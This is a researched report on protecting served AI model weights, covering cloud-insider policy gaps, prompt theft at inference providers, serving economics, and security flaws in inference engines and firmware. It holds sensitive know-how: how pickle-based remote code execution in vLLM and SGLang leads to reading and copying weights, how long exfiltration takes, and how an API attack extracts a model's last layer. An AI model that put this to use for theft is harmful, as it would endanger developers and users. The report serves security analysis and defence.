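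Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires a model that needs ASL-3 security to be highly protected against most attackers who try to steal its weights. These attackers include criminal groups, terrorist organisations, Anthropic's own employees and "corporate espionage teams". Habryka, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that this last group must include corporate espionage teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. With a senior executive's approval, a team at one of these companies would have almost unlimited physical access to machines that held Claude's weights, and Habryka doubted that Anthropic could stop such a team.

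Jason Clinton, who works on security at Anthropic, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments, including the clouds, and had made no exceptions. Clinton said it wasn't possible to discuss particular partnerships. Habryka then asked whether the protections would hold even if a cloud company's executives approved the theft. Clinton answered briefly, pointing to a change Anthropic had made to the policy on May 14, 2025.

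That change concerned insiders. According to Anthropic's log of policy versions, the earlier text explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the ASL-3 security standard. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had compromised them. The policy defines sophisticated insiders as those who have lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access.

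Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky argued that the policy therefore did not cover the attack Habryka described. He thought it natural to count people at a partner company as insiders if they had authorised access, because they pose much the same security problem as a developer's own staff. Habryka replied that nearly everyone consulted had taken "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic. On Anthropic's reading, a competitor could become an insider just by hosting the model.

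Habryka had expected the exclusion to cover 50 to 100 people, but estimated that the broader definition would cover 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights, and believed that more people had it inside Anthropic than at the partners. Habryka answered that the policy's wording referred to access to the *systems* that process the weights. A data-centre executive might be able to walk up to such a machine without having permission to see the weights. Karnofsky conceded having meant authorised access to the weights, and didn't know why the policy was worded differently. Karnofsky also guessed that people who could only log in to the same machines would find it quite difficult to take the weights.

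They disagreed less about the likelihood of an attack. Karnofsky doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from partners, or that executives would approve a theft before AI became far more capable. Habryka also thought an attempt unlikely, estimating about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would try within a year. Another participant thought even that too high, since a company caught stealing from a customer would face criminal charges and lasting damage to its business. Karnofsky's main concern at ASL-3 was terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and protection against most opportunistic attackers seemed sufficient to stop them.

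Neither side offered evidence about the machines themselves. Clinton gave no details of the protections, and Habryka accepted that publishing them could help attackers. Habryka's count of insiders was a guess. In the exchange, two Anthropic employees considered sophisticated insiders at a cloud company to be outside the ASL-3 commitment. As Anthropic reads that standard, a company can meet it without being able to stop senior staff at a cloud company from taking the weights.

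Karnofsky promised to press for a clarification or revision in the next version of the policy. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reports that version 3.0 keeps at least ASL-3 protections, including security controls, for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The protection this commitment gives against operators depends on who counts as an insider under it.

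### The Dragos study of inference providers

Outsiders rarely learn how well operators defend their machines, partly because companies can keep breaches quiet. IAPS notes that OpenAI chose not to notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone. In November 2026 the security company Dragos published an unusual outside test. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), by the company's chief research officer, describes the test.

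Between July and November, Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each contained a unique web link and a set of fake login credentials, known as canary tokens. The credentials were keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts. Dragos put each secret in only one place, so any attempt to use it revealed which prompt someone had read and which service had received it.

The test uncovered breaches at three inference providers, companies that run models for others. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), the earliest breach began in mid-July, and none of the providers knew about the thefts until the researchers told them. The same attacker appears to have broken into two of them, because someone used secrets from both on the same rented server.

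The largest breach involved a couple of hundred keys that Dragos had sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. The attacker stole every request from those periods, including some that the provider rejected before any model processed them. The attacker was therefore copying requests as they arrived, rather than deeper in the serving system. Real customers' prompts passed through the same systems, and Dragos considers it almost certain that the attacker copied those too.

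Other prompts leaked without a break-in. Sellers on one marketplace for AI inference offered models at the lowest prices, recorded the requests and collected their contents. A routing service also forwarded some customers' requests to that marketplace without telling the customers. When Dragos traced about 2,000 routes, it found several hundred systems it couldn't identify.

OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many inference providers, responded by removing three of them. It also withdrew 125 model endpoints from its "Zero Data Retention" option, under which providers are not supposed to routinely store prompts. It said the findings showed no breach of its own systems. As of December 1, it had not named the three providers, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026).

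Dragos showed theft of prompts, not weights. An attacker who copies requests where they enter a service may never reach the machines that hold the model. The hidden resellers are also mainly a problem for users and for open models, which anyone can host. A provider can instantly forward a prompt to another company, but that company can't run a closed model without its weights.

The study is more informative about how long a break-in can go unnoticed. Three companies whose business is running models learned that thieves were copying their customers' data only because the thieves tried the planted keys. A thief who copied a model's weights and ran them privately would set off no such alarm. So an operator's statement that it knows of no theft is weak evidence that the weights are safe, unless the operator can also show how it would have noticed one.

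## Why does cheaper serving put weights on more machines?

Developers let outside operators run machines that hold their weights largely because serving takes more machines than the developers own. Computing was Anthropic's largest operating expense in the second quarter of 2026, at $5.6 billion, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). At that scale, even small savings matter. Getting more answers from each machine reduces the number of copies of the weights needed to serve a given amount of traffic. But many other savings come from using whatever machines are cheap or available, which spreads the weights over more places. Lower prices also attract more traffic.

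### What a token costs

Each decoding pass reads weights from HBM, and the operator pays for the accelerators whether one user benefits or hundreds do. In the earlier example of a trillion-weight model on eight chips, a pass took about 24 milliseconds. Suppose each chip costs $2 an hour. With a single user, the eight chips generate about 150,000 tokens an hour for $16, or $107 per million tokens. If 250 users share every pass, the same $16 pays for 37.5 million tokens, at about 43 cents per million. (This leaves out the KV cache and the network, which make real serving dearer.)

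Batching stops saving money at a certain size, which Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, derives for the research organisation Epoch AI. If a weight takes up p bytes and the chip reads B bytes per second, reading that weight takes p/B seconds. Using it takes two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so a chip that performs C operations per second needs 2b/C seconds for a batch of b tokens. The two times are equal when

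b = (p × C) / (2 × B)

For Nvidia's H100 with two-byte weights, C is about 10¹⁵ and B is about 3.3 × 10¹², which gives a batch of roughly 300. A smaller batch raises the cost per token because the arithmetic units sit idle waiting for memory, while a larger one slows every response without lowering that cost. Once a replica's batch reaches that size, it is better in Erdil's simple model to send further requests to another replica, which means loading another copy of the weights.

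*DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025), from the German AI company Aleph Alpha, explains that mixture-of-experts models need many more users to achieve the same savings per user, because different tokens use different experts. In Kimi K3, one user's pass reads 16 of the 896 experts, or about 1.8%. If experts were chosen at random for each token, a batch of 100 users would read about 84% of them, or 0.84% per user. Sharing the pass among 100 users would therefore only halve each user's share of the expert reads, while in a model without experts it would cut each user's share of the weight reads a hundredfold.

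Long conversations also limit batching, because their KV caches take up memory that other requests would need. *RoofLang* (2026) models DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open model, on 64 Nvidia GB300 chips. With conversations of 64,000 tokens, up to 32,768 requests fit at once, and each accounts for about 25 MiB of weight reading per pass. With conversations of a million tokens, only 2,048 fit, and each accounts for 397 MiB. Both work out to about 794 GiB per pass, so with the longer conversations the chips read the same amount of weight data to serve a sixteenth as many requests.

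### From traffic to copies

The number of copies follows from a simple division:

replicas needed = peak tokens per second ÷ tokens per second per replica

The operator rounds the result up and adds spares for failures and repairs. The calculation uses peak rather than average demand because users won't wait hours for an answer.

Suppose a service needs 1,000 servers at its peak, each with eight accelerators, and the model takes up 1 TB. The operator can put a whole replica on each server or spread each replica over four servers. The table again uses AMD's MI300X and assumes the same total throughput either way.

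| | One server per replica | Four servers per replica |
|---|---|---|
| Full copies of the model | 1,000 | 250 |
| Weights on each server | 1 TB | 250 GB |
| Weights on each chip | 125 GB | About 31 GB |
| Memory left on each server | 0.54 TB | 1.29 TB |
| Servers a thief must read | 1 | 4 |

Both layouts put weights on all 1,000 servers. Spreading each replica across four servers leaves about 2.4 times as much memory for users' conversations, which allows larger batches. It also offers some protection against theft, because each server holds only a quarter of the model. That protection is weaker if the operator cuts every replica the same way, because a thief with one quarter could then take the others from any of the 250 groups.

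Spreading a model across servers also puts sensitive traffic on the network that used to stay inside one server, including intermediate results at every layer and sometimes slices of the weights. Operators have a strong reason to avoid anything that delays this traffic, including security checks, because communication can already take most of the completion time. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) simulated 192 ways of running the smaller DeepSeek V4 Flash. On average, communication between chips took 95.6% of the completion time, and the slowest set-up took about 20 times as long as the fastest.

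### What DeepSeek disclosed

Few companies publish figures for a real fleet, and DeepSeek's account from early 2025 is still the most detailed. DeepSeek's models are open, but serving a closed model of similar size would have similar costs.

DeepSeek's account covers the 24 hours from noon on February 27, 2025, for two models of the same size, V3 and R1. In a text reposted by the GPU company Atlas Cloud, DeepSeek reported using 278 servers at the peak and 226.75 on average, each with eight of Nvidia's H800 chips. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) gives the traffic as 608 billion input tokens and 168 billion output tokens. At $2 per chip per hour, the servers cost $87,072 for the day. DeepSeek calculated that revenue would have been $562,027, or 545% more than the cost, if every customer had paid R1's full price.

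According to the published speeds, one server handled about 73,700 input tokens or 14,800 output tokens per second. The day's traffic therefore needed about 95 servers for prefill and 131 for decode, and the total matches the reported average. DeepSeek spread each prefill copy over four servers and each decode copy over 18, so the fleet held about 24 prefill copies and seven decode copies on an average of 1,814 chips. Each model had 671 billion weights, mostly stored at one byte each, and could just about have run on two servers. At two servers per copy, the same fleet would have held about 113 copies instead of 31.

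At night, when traffic fell, DeepSeek reassigned some of its serving machines to research and training. This saves money, but if a company did the same with a closed model, researchers would run less restricted software on machines that might still hold remnants of the production weights.

In October 2026 DeepSeek released DeepInfer, its serving software. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek把核心商业秘密也开源了* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a design that uses ordinary eight-chip servers for prefill and tightly linked groups of 64 to 128 chips for decode. One cluster processes 155 trillion tokens a day, about 200 times what DeepSeek's whole fleet handled on that day in 2025, though with a different model. DeepSeek didn't reveal how many clusters or chips it has, so outsiders can't repeat the count of copies.

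Anthropic has disclosed how much it spends on computing, but not how many machines it uses. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, and that it estimated less than a third went to serving customers. Most of the rest went to research and development. Spending is only a rough guide to the number of machines, but the split is consistent with the earlier comparison, in which serving didn't clearly use more machines than training.

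### Speed costs machines

An operator can make answers appear faster by splitting the model over more chips, so that each has less to read, and by running smaller batches, so that less data crosses the network. Both methods mean that each chip generates fewer tokens. Splitting also has a limit, because adding chips increases the time they spend coordinating.

Erdil estimates both ends of this trade-off for running Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B on H100 chips. Eight chips can serve 58 users at 61 tokens per second each, which is a sensible balance of speed and price. The fastest possible arrangement reaches 122 tokens per second but needs 48 chips to serve a single user.

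Measurements of newer hardware show a similar pattern. The research firm SemiAnalysis lists DeepSeek V4 Pro on Nvidia's GB200 at 65,387 tokens per second per chip when each user gets 100 tokens per second. At 200 per user, the figure falls to 3,017 and the cost rises from $0.008 to $0.17 per million tokens. An operator that doubled the speed for everyone would therefore need nearly 22 times as many chips for the same traffic. The number of extra copies of the weights would depend on how many chips the operator spread each copy across.

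### Pressures that spread the weights

Companies that host models offer deployments in several regions to shorten delays and to keep the service running if one region fails. *Fireworks AI* (Bordeaux, 2026) describes both uses at the hosting company of that name. The gain in speed is often small. Erdil puts a round trip to a server at around 100 milliseconds, while a 500-token answer at 60 tokens per second takes more than eight seconds. The gain matters more for a program that makes hundreds of short calls in a row.

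Each region needs at least one full copy of the weights, even if it has few users, and separate regions can't share capacity. Suppose three regions each need 400 replicas in their own busy hour and 100 at other times. If their busy hours don't overlap, a shared fleet needs 600 replicas, while three local fleets need 1,200 in total. Each region also has its own technicians and government.

Companies that serve models have reason to take capacity from any supplier, because prices vary widely and supply is short. *inference-fleet-sim* (2026), a planning tool for operators, puts the yearly cost of the same 24-node fleet between $315,000 and $1.47 million, depending on the provider. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic signed deals with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion for the use of its Nvidia chips. The trade site Forkast also reports that Anthropic has a six-year, $10 billion agreement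 with Volta Infra for a site in Norway.

According to Forlini, Anthropic built software that places work on different chips across its cloud suppliers, which lowers costs and reduces its dependence on any one supplier. If such a system can start a model on any of these clouds, whoever controls the system may be able to send the weights to a badly protected cloud. New capacity is also most valuable when it arrives quickly, which leaves less time to inspect its operator.

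**Mixed chips.** Anthropic's system covers AMD's GPUs as well as the Amazon, Google and Nvidia chips already mentioned. DeepInfer runs on Nvidia and Huawei chips, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek announces open-sourcing inference framework DeepInfer to reduce compute costs, energy consumption* (2026). Each chip family needs its own drivers, firmware and low-level code, all of which runs close to plaintext weights. Mixing chips also complicates confidential computing, which slows serving even on suitable hardware. Jain and colleagues point out that one accelerator outside the protected environment breaks the chain of protection for the whole replica.

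A model with few users leaves reserved chips idle, so hosting companies pool them. Fireworks AI's cheaper option uses shared capacity, while customers who want stronger isolation reserve their own GPUs. Sharing brings other tenants closer to the weights. Jain and colleagues cite an attack called TunnelS, in which a different host copied the contents of HBM while the PCIe link was idle, without interrupting the model. Sharing one base model among many customers' adapters saves even more memory but creates other risks.

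A replica that takes minutes to load can't help with a sudden rush of requests, so operators have a reason to keep the weights close to the chips. *BatchGen* (2026) tested its software on servers with 2 TB of ordinary memory and a 200-gigabit network, which it calls common for large-scale serving. Such a server can hold a complete 1 TB model in memory. Loading the model from there could take only a few seconds, while fetching it over the network would take at least 40.

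Standby servers weaken confidentiality because they hold the weights before they have any requests to answer. If the operator keeps 200 of them alongside the 1,000 servers in the example, the weights are on 1,200 machines. Encrypting the cached weights reduces the exposure, but the server then has to decrypt them during the surge in requests that the cache was meant for. Keeping the cache in plaintext saves that time but leaves a readable copy in the host's memory.

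New models often run badly at first, but software updates quickly improve their performance. Nvidia claimed that about a month of software work cut the cost of serving DeepSeek V4 by up to a factor of five (Tarre, 2026, *Nvidia says software cuts DeepSeek V4 token costs fivefold*). On AMD's chips, SemiAnalysis measured a more than hundredfold improvement by day 26, though from a very poor start.

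An operator that spends a month auditing such an update may pay several times more per token in the meantime. This creates pressure to use unfinished code. Artificial Analysis' *Inference Serving Configurations* lists the set-ups behind its tests of serving speed, including one submitted by Nvidia that uses a development version of vLLM with Nvidia's own patches. Refusing an update also hurts security, because more machines hold weights. If the update really makes each server five times as productive, 200 servers could replace the 1,000 in the example, and 800 fewer machines would hold weights.

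Some customers won't send their data to an outside company. A founder who resells access to AI models told Tencent's technology news service, 腾讯科技, that businesses with this concern had begun installing models privately (*38美元，DeepSeek算了一笔赚钱的账*). This keeps the customer's data in-house, but if the model is closed, its developer has to send the weights outside the company.

*The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) describes companies and national clouds that buy a single eight-GPU server and use less than 1% of its arithmetic capacity. A hundred such customers would hold a hundred full copies of the weights, for traffic that a few replicas in a large data centre could probably handle.

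### Pressures towards fewer copies

The same paper finds that the cost per token of DeepSeek-R1 falls as deployments grow from 8 to 96 and then 320 GPUs. In the 96-GPU case, twelve servers cost $252 and generate 963 million tokens an hour, or about 26 cents per million tokens. Only a large service has enough users to fill the batches these clusters need. Cost therefore pushes big services towards a few large sites, which a developer can inspect and guard more easily than dozens of small ones.

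Compression reduces the hardware each replica needs. Erdil estimates that a 70-billion-weight Llama model runs most economically on 13 H100s at 16 bits per weight, but on four H100s at 4 bits, for a third of the cost. Each new Nvidia generation in Erdil's comparison also roughly halved the number of GPUs a replica needs at a given cost per token.

A smaller replica can also be easier to steal. Erdil notes that compression helps most when it lets a model fit on a single chip or server, but anyone who breaks into that server can then reach the whole model. *Tokenomics, behind the scenes*, by the hosting company Umans, cites SemiAnalysis measurements in which Kimi K3 produced about ten times as many tokens per chip on one B300 server as on two linked B200 servers. With a gap that large, few operators would split the model just so that a thief had to read two machines. A 4-bit copy of a trillion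 weights is also only 500 GB, so it takes half as long to copy out as an 8-bit version.

Higher throughput per replica reduces the number of replicas only if traffic grows more slowly than throughput. According to figures Bordeaux collected, Fireworks AI processed 140 billion tokens a day in July 2024 and more than 40 trillion a day in July 2026, over 280 times as many. A host with that growth would have needed 280 times the throughput per replica to keep the number of replicas constant.

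## How can an attacker get from the public interface to the weights?

A customer of an AI service sends prompts and receives answers, and neither contains any weights. To steal the model over that connection, an attacker needs a mistake in the serving software. The most serious kind allows remote code execution, meaning someone elsewhere on the network can run their own program on the server. Researchers found many such mistakes in inference engines in 2025 and 2026, and in November 2026 an intruder used one to break into a company that sells private inference.

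### Why inference engines are exposed

An inference engine has to interpret whatever strangers send it. Plain text is fairly easy to handle safely, but many models now accept images, audio and video, and engines pass these files to older decoding programs that have flaws. In October 2026, for example, vLLM's developers fixed a flaw that let an uploaded image reach Ghostscript, a program for printer file formats. If the machine had an outdated Ghostscript, whoever sent the image could run commands with the engine's privileges, according to vuln.today's *Vllm*, a catalogue of the engine's flaws.

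Engines also change quickly. vLLM went from version 0.14.1 in early February 2026 to 0.32.0 in late October, or about one numbered release every two weeks. Any new feature can introduce a mistake, and operators have to install the fixes at the same pace. *Breaking AI Inference Systems* (Ventuzelo, 2025), a talk about finding flaws for a hacking contest, lists "new & fast-moving codebase" and the amount of code that outsiders can reach over the network among the reasons for choosing targets.

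Another weakness comes from splitting a model across chips. The engine then runs as several processes, which are programs with separate memory. Typically, one process receives users' requests, and a worker process for each chip runs that chip's part of the model. Several engines packed the messages between these processes with pickle, a Python data format. Pickled data can contain instructions that run when the receiver unpacks it. This is harmless while only the engine's own processes can send messages. But if a process accepts messages from other machines without checking the sender, anyone who can reach it over the network can run code there.

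Each worker process in an inference engine holds a slice of the weights, and the other workers often run on the same machine. By contrast, an intruder who takes over an ordinary web server usually still has to find the valuable data somewhere else.

### The NEAR AI breach

NEAR AI serves open models to customers who want privacy. In its confidential mode, the engine processes requests inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), the isolated area that confidential computing creates, so even the company shouldn't be able to read them. On November 8, 2026, an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang to run code on one of the company's inference servers. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the intruder then moved into other systems.

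NEAR AI confirmed that the intruder downloaded the names and email addresses of about 100 users of Private Chat, a product it had already retired, along with some users' plan and balance information. The intruder also took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older system outside the TEE. Two customers' API keys appeared in logs, and NEAR AI revoked them. It found no sign that the intruder had opened uploaded files or stored Private Chat conversations.

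On the inference server, the intruder could have watched requests, including confidential ones, as the engine processed them that day. The TEE couldn't protect against a flaw in SGLang. SGLang ran inside the TEE, as The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) explains, so an intruder who controlled SGLang was inside too.

The models were open, so no secret weights were exposed. With a closed model, the intruder could probably have read the weights too, since the engine needs both weights and requests in plaintext. NEAR AI installed a fix on all its inference servers and reported the flaw to SGLang's developers. As of November 10, it had not disclosed which flaw the intruder used or which versions of SGLang contained it, so other operators could not easily tell whether they were affected.

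### The same mistakes in many engines

Researchers had been warning about this kind of flaw for two years. In 2024 a team at Oligo Security noticed that Llama Stack, Meta's serving software, unpacked pickled messages from any sender. Meta fixed the problem that October, but the team later found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. In *ShadowMQ*, Lumelsky (2025) traced the spread to programmers copying whole files from one project into another. SGLang's vulnerable file, for example, began with the note "Adapted from vLLM".

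vLLM and Nvidia fixed their versions in May 2025 and Modular did so in June. In November 2025 Lumelsky reported that SGLang's fixes were still incomplete. The team also found thousands of these message channels open to the public internet, some of which clearly belonged to working inference services. Companies that make closed models rarely disclose which engine they use, but SGLang's published list of adopters included xAI, the developer of Grok, as well as Amazon, Google and Microsoft's clouds.

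A related vLLM flaw from April 2025 got the maximum severity score, 10.0. It affected an add-on called Mooncake, whose message channels accepted connections from every network the machine was on, according to *CVE-2025-32444* (2025), a record from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

*Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, by the security company Wiz, describes mistakes in Nvidia's Triton, another widely used inference server. An error message revealed the name of a private memory area, and another function failed to check whether a customer was entitled to use that area. Together these mistakes could let an outsider take over the server, and Wiz named model theft as one possible result. SecurityWeek reports that two of the three flaws involved were rated "high" and one "medium", so an operator who looked only for critical flaws could have missed the danger. Nvidia published the fix on August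 4, 2025, 81 days after Wiz reported the problem.

Orca Security found two more flaws in SGLang's message handling, disclosed in March 2026. In May, CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026). OSV's *PYSEC-2026-536* (2026) gives the worst of these three a score of 9.8. In mid-July, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) recorded another flaw, this one in a feature that backs up a model's experts.

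On July 30, CERT/CC published six more flaws, without a patch, after failing to coordinate with SGLang's developers. By then the developers had started replacing pickle with a safer format, but pickle was still the default. One of the six flaws was in a debugging tool, and Action1's *CVE-2026-15969* reports a public demonstration of an attack on it. In October, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026) described a very similar flaw in the same tool.

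Another of the July flaws was in an SGLang function that sends a running model's weights to other machines. If the operator had set no API key, anyone who could reach the server could use that function to copy the whole model without running any code on the server. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-15978* (2026) scores this flaw at only 7.5. The scoring system counts damage to secrecy, data correctness and availability, so a flaw that only leaks data scores lower than one that gives control of the machine. An operator with secret weights shouldn't use the scores alone to decide what to fix first.

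LMCache, a program that stores KV caches for engines, had a pickle flaw too. The security company JFrog disclosed it on October 7, 2026, when no fix existed. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) notes that the separate cache server accepts connections only from its own machine by default. But LMCache's example for Kubernetes makes the server listen on every network interface, which an operator might want when several machines share a cache.

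The newest case is in llama.cpp, an engine popular for running models on private machines. *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) reports a flaw in the optional component that spreads a model over several computers. The llama.cpp developers released the fix two days before the disclosure on November 26.

| Disclosed | Software | Severity (out of 10) | Cause | Condition | Source |
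|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | vLLM | 10.0 | Pickled messages from any sender | Mooncake add-on in use | INCIBE |
| August 2025 | Triton | "High" | Leaked memory name and a missing check | Python component in use | Wiz |
| February 2026 | vLLM | 9.8 | Memory error in video handling | Model accepts video | Orca Security |
| March 2026 | SGLang | 9.8 | Pickled messages from any sender | Either of two optional features on | Orca Security |
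| May 2026 | SGLang | 9.8 | Pickled messages from any sender | Image and video generation on | OSV |
| July 2026 | SGLang | 9.1 | Pickled messages from any sender | Expert backup on | INCIBE |
| July 2026 | SGLang | 7.5 | No access check on copying weights | No API key set | INCIBE |
| October 2026 | LMCache | 9.8 | Pickled messages from any sender | Cache open to other machines | The Hacker News |
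| October 2026 | SGLang | 9.2 | Debugging tool runs submitted code | Debugging tool on | OffSeq |
| October 2026 | vLLM | 8.8 | Forged references to shared memory | Optional cache on, multi-part deployment | vuln.today |
| November 2026 | llama.cpp | 9.8 | Missing check on where data goes | Optional multi-computer mode on | Faisal |

The scores come from different versions of the scale, so small differences mean little. They also describe the danger to a server that meets the condition, and many servers don't. Of the 20 vLLM flaws that vuln.today lists for October 2026, 15 mainly let an attacker crash or stall the service. Three could let an attacker run code, but each required an unusual setting or outdated software elsewhere on the machine.

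Public requests also don't reach many of the pickle flaws. A careful operator puts a gateway in front of the engine and closes its internal message channels to the outside, so an attacker on the internet can't reach them. The flaws in media handling are harder to block this way, because the harmful file arrives in what looks like a normal request. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2018* describes another vLLM flaw that any user with access to the affected interface could exploit without reaching an internal channel. An attacker who gets in through such a request may then be able to exploit the internal flaws.

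### From running code to stealing the model

An intruder who can run code on a serving machine still has to read the weights and get them out.

The intruder's code starts with the permissions of the process that contains the flaw. One of vLLM's October flaws let an attacker run code in the process that receives requests, and another let an attacker run code in a worker. The worker can read its slice of the weights directly. The receiving process doesn't have the weights in memory, but it may be able to read the model's files on disk, because it often loads its text-splitting rules from the same folder. It may also have credentials for the storage that holds the weights. The NEAR AI breach shows how far an intruder can get from one server. The company replaced all its credentials afterwards.

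Operators can give each process its own user account and block it from files and devices it doesn't need. But they often start from ready-made images that grant broad privileges. LMCache's official images, for example, run the program as root, though a container may still limit what it can do. Separate processes also need a way to exchange data quickly, and this can undo the separation. Triton runs the model's code in a separate process, but Wiz got in through the memory that the two processes shared.

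Sharding adds a further step, which will delay an intruder more than stop one. In the trillion-weight example, each of the eight workers holds 125 GB of the model, which is useless without the rest. If all the workers run on one server under the same account, an intruder who controls one can probably reach the others. Spreading the replica over several servers may not help much, because the servers normally run the same software with the same flaws and are connected by the engine's message channels.

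Then the intruder has to copy the data. A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so the time depends on the connection:

| Speed of the outgoing connection | Time to copy 1 TB |
|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | About 22 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second | About 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 10 gigabits per second | About 13 minutes |

The NEAR AI intruder had access to the inference server for up to a day. At one gigabit per second, a full day would have been enough to copy a terabyte ten times. A slower copy may attract less attention, unless the operator enforces a cap on how much data may leave (an egress limit).

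### Learning about a model from its answers

An attacker can also study the model through ordinary requests, without breaking into anything. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) describes an attack that recovered a small part of the weights of several commercial models this way. The attack targeted the last layer, which turns the model's internal result into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

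The internal result is a list of *h* numbers, called *x*, and the last layer multiplies it by a matrix of weights *W*:

scores = W × x

*W* has one row for each token and *h* columns. A vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, while *h* is usually a few thousand, so the scores can vary in only *h* independent ways. If *h* were 2, every list of scores would be a mixture of the same two columns, and anyone who had seen two lists that weren't multiples of each other could build all later ones from them. The researchers found *h* by collecting more than *h* lists and counting how many were independent. They also recovered *W* from the same lists, except for an unknown *h*-by-*h* matrix that mixes its columns.

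The services didn't publish full lists of scores, but some let customers raise the scores of chosen tokens and see the probabilities of the top few. The researchers combined these two features to reconstruct the rest. For less than $20, they recovered the last layers of OpenAI's Ada and Babbage models and confirmed that *h* was 1,024 and 2,048, respectively. They also found *h* for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but kept it secret, and estimated that recovering the model's whole last layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder. OpenAI, for instance, stopped customers from combining the two features.

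The method doesn't extend to the rest of the model. It works because the last layer is a single multiplication whose results the customer can see, whereas the results of earlier layers pass through many further steps that aren't simple multiplications. In a trillion-weight model with a vocabulary of 160,000 and an *h* of 7,000, the last layer would have about 1.1 billion weights, or 0.1% of the total, and someone with only that layer couldn't run the model.

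### Why distillation doesn't copy the weights

A distillation attack trains a model, called the student, until its answers resemble the original's. The student has its own architecture and starting weights, and training doesn't require its weights to match the original's.

Even a perfect imitation wouldn't reveal the original weights, because different weights can produce identical answers. For example, swapping two units inside a layer, together with all their incoming and outgoing connections, moves many of the stored numbers but doesn't change what the model computes. A large model has an enormous number of such rearrangements, and an attacker can't tell from the answers which one the developer has.

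The answers also contain much less data than the weights. With a vocabulary of 160,000, a token can contain at most about 17.3 bits, so a million answers of 500 tokens each contain at most about 1.1 GB, roughly a thousandth of a 1 TB model. The student can still become useful because it usually has general abilities from earlier training and needs the answers only to improve them. It learns most about the subjects the attacker asked about and may differ widely from the original on others.

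A developer has to look for signs of distillation in customers' accounts and requests, because the serving machines work normally throughout.

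## How far must chips, firmware and drivers be trusted?

An inference engine depends on a lot of code from other companies. The operating system controls which memory the engine may use, a driver passes its work to the accelerators, and small processors on the motherboard and inside the chips start up the hardware. A serious flaw in one of these layers can expose the weights even if the engine has none.

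The trusted computing base for served weights is everything whose failure could expose them. It includes the accelerator's driver and, on most of these servers, the Linux kernel, which has about 40 million lines of source code, though any one server uses only part of them.

The table goes down through the layers beneath the engine, again without confidential computing.

| Layer | What it could read | Who can update it |
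|---|---|---|
| Container runtime, which starts the engine's container | Files and memory of every container on the same operating system | Whoever administers the operating system |
| GPU driver | Everything in the accelerators' memory | The same administrator, with versions from the chip maker |
| Operating system | All programs' memory, and the accelerators' through the driver | Developer in a rented virtual machine, operator or developer elsewhere |
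| Hypervisor | The virtual machine's memory and the accelerators' | Operator |
| Accelerator firmware, the built-in software that runs the chip | Everything in the accelerator's memory | Chip maker writes it; the driver delivers part, and the operator can install the rest |
| Network cards | Passing data, and any memory open to remote access | Operator, with the manufacturer's firmware |
| Switches between accelerators | Passing data | Operator, with the manufacturer's firmware |
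| Baseboard management controller | Little directly, but it can change what the server boots | Operator, with the server maker's firmware |
| Boot firmware | Host memory, by altering the operating system as it starts | Operator, or anyone who controls the management controller |

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that an Nvidia GPU exposes its control settings and memory directly to its host. With confidential computing off, the operator's administrators can read and change both without exploiting a flaw. The flaws below matter mainly because they could give similar power to someone who isn't an administrator.

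### Flaws in the layers

The Nvidia Container Toolkit, which connects containers to Nvidia GPUs, runs with root privileges. In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in the toolkit with a severity of 9.0 out of 10. A malicious container image could use it to escape its container and take over the host. Wiz had found another escape in the toolkit in September 2024, and Nvidia's first fix for it was incomplete.

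Such escapes are most dangerous when several customers' containers share a host, because any customer can supply the malicious image. A developer that runs only its own images is exposed only if an attacker alters one of them. If the container runs in a rented virtual machine, an intruder who escapes the container is still confined to that virtual machine, but this doesn't protect the weights because they are in the same virtual machine.

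Nvidia publishes regular security bulletins for its GPU drivers. The October 2025 bulletin included CVE-2025-23280, a memory error in the Linux driver. An attacker who can already run programs on the machine might be able to use it to gain higher privileges.

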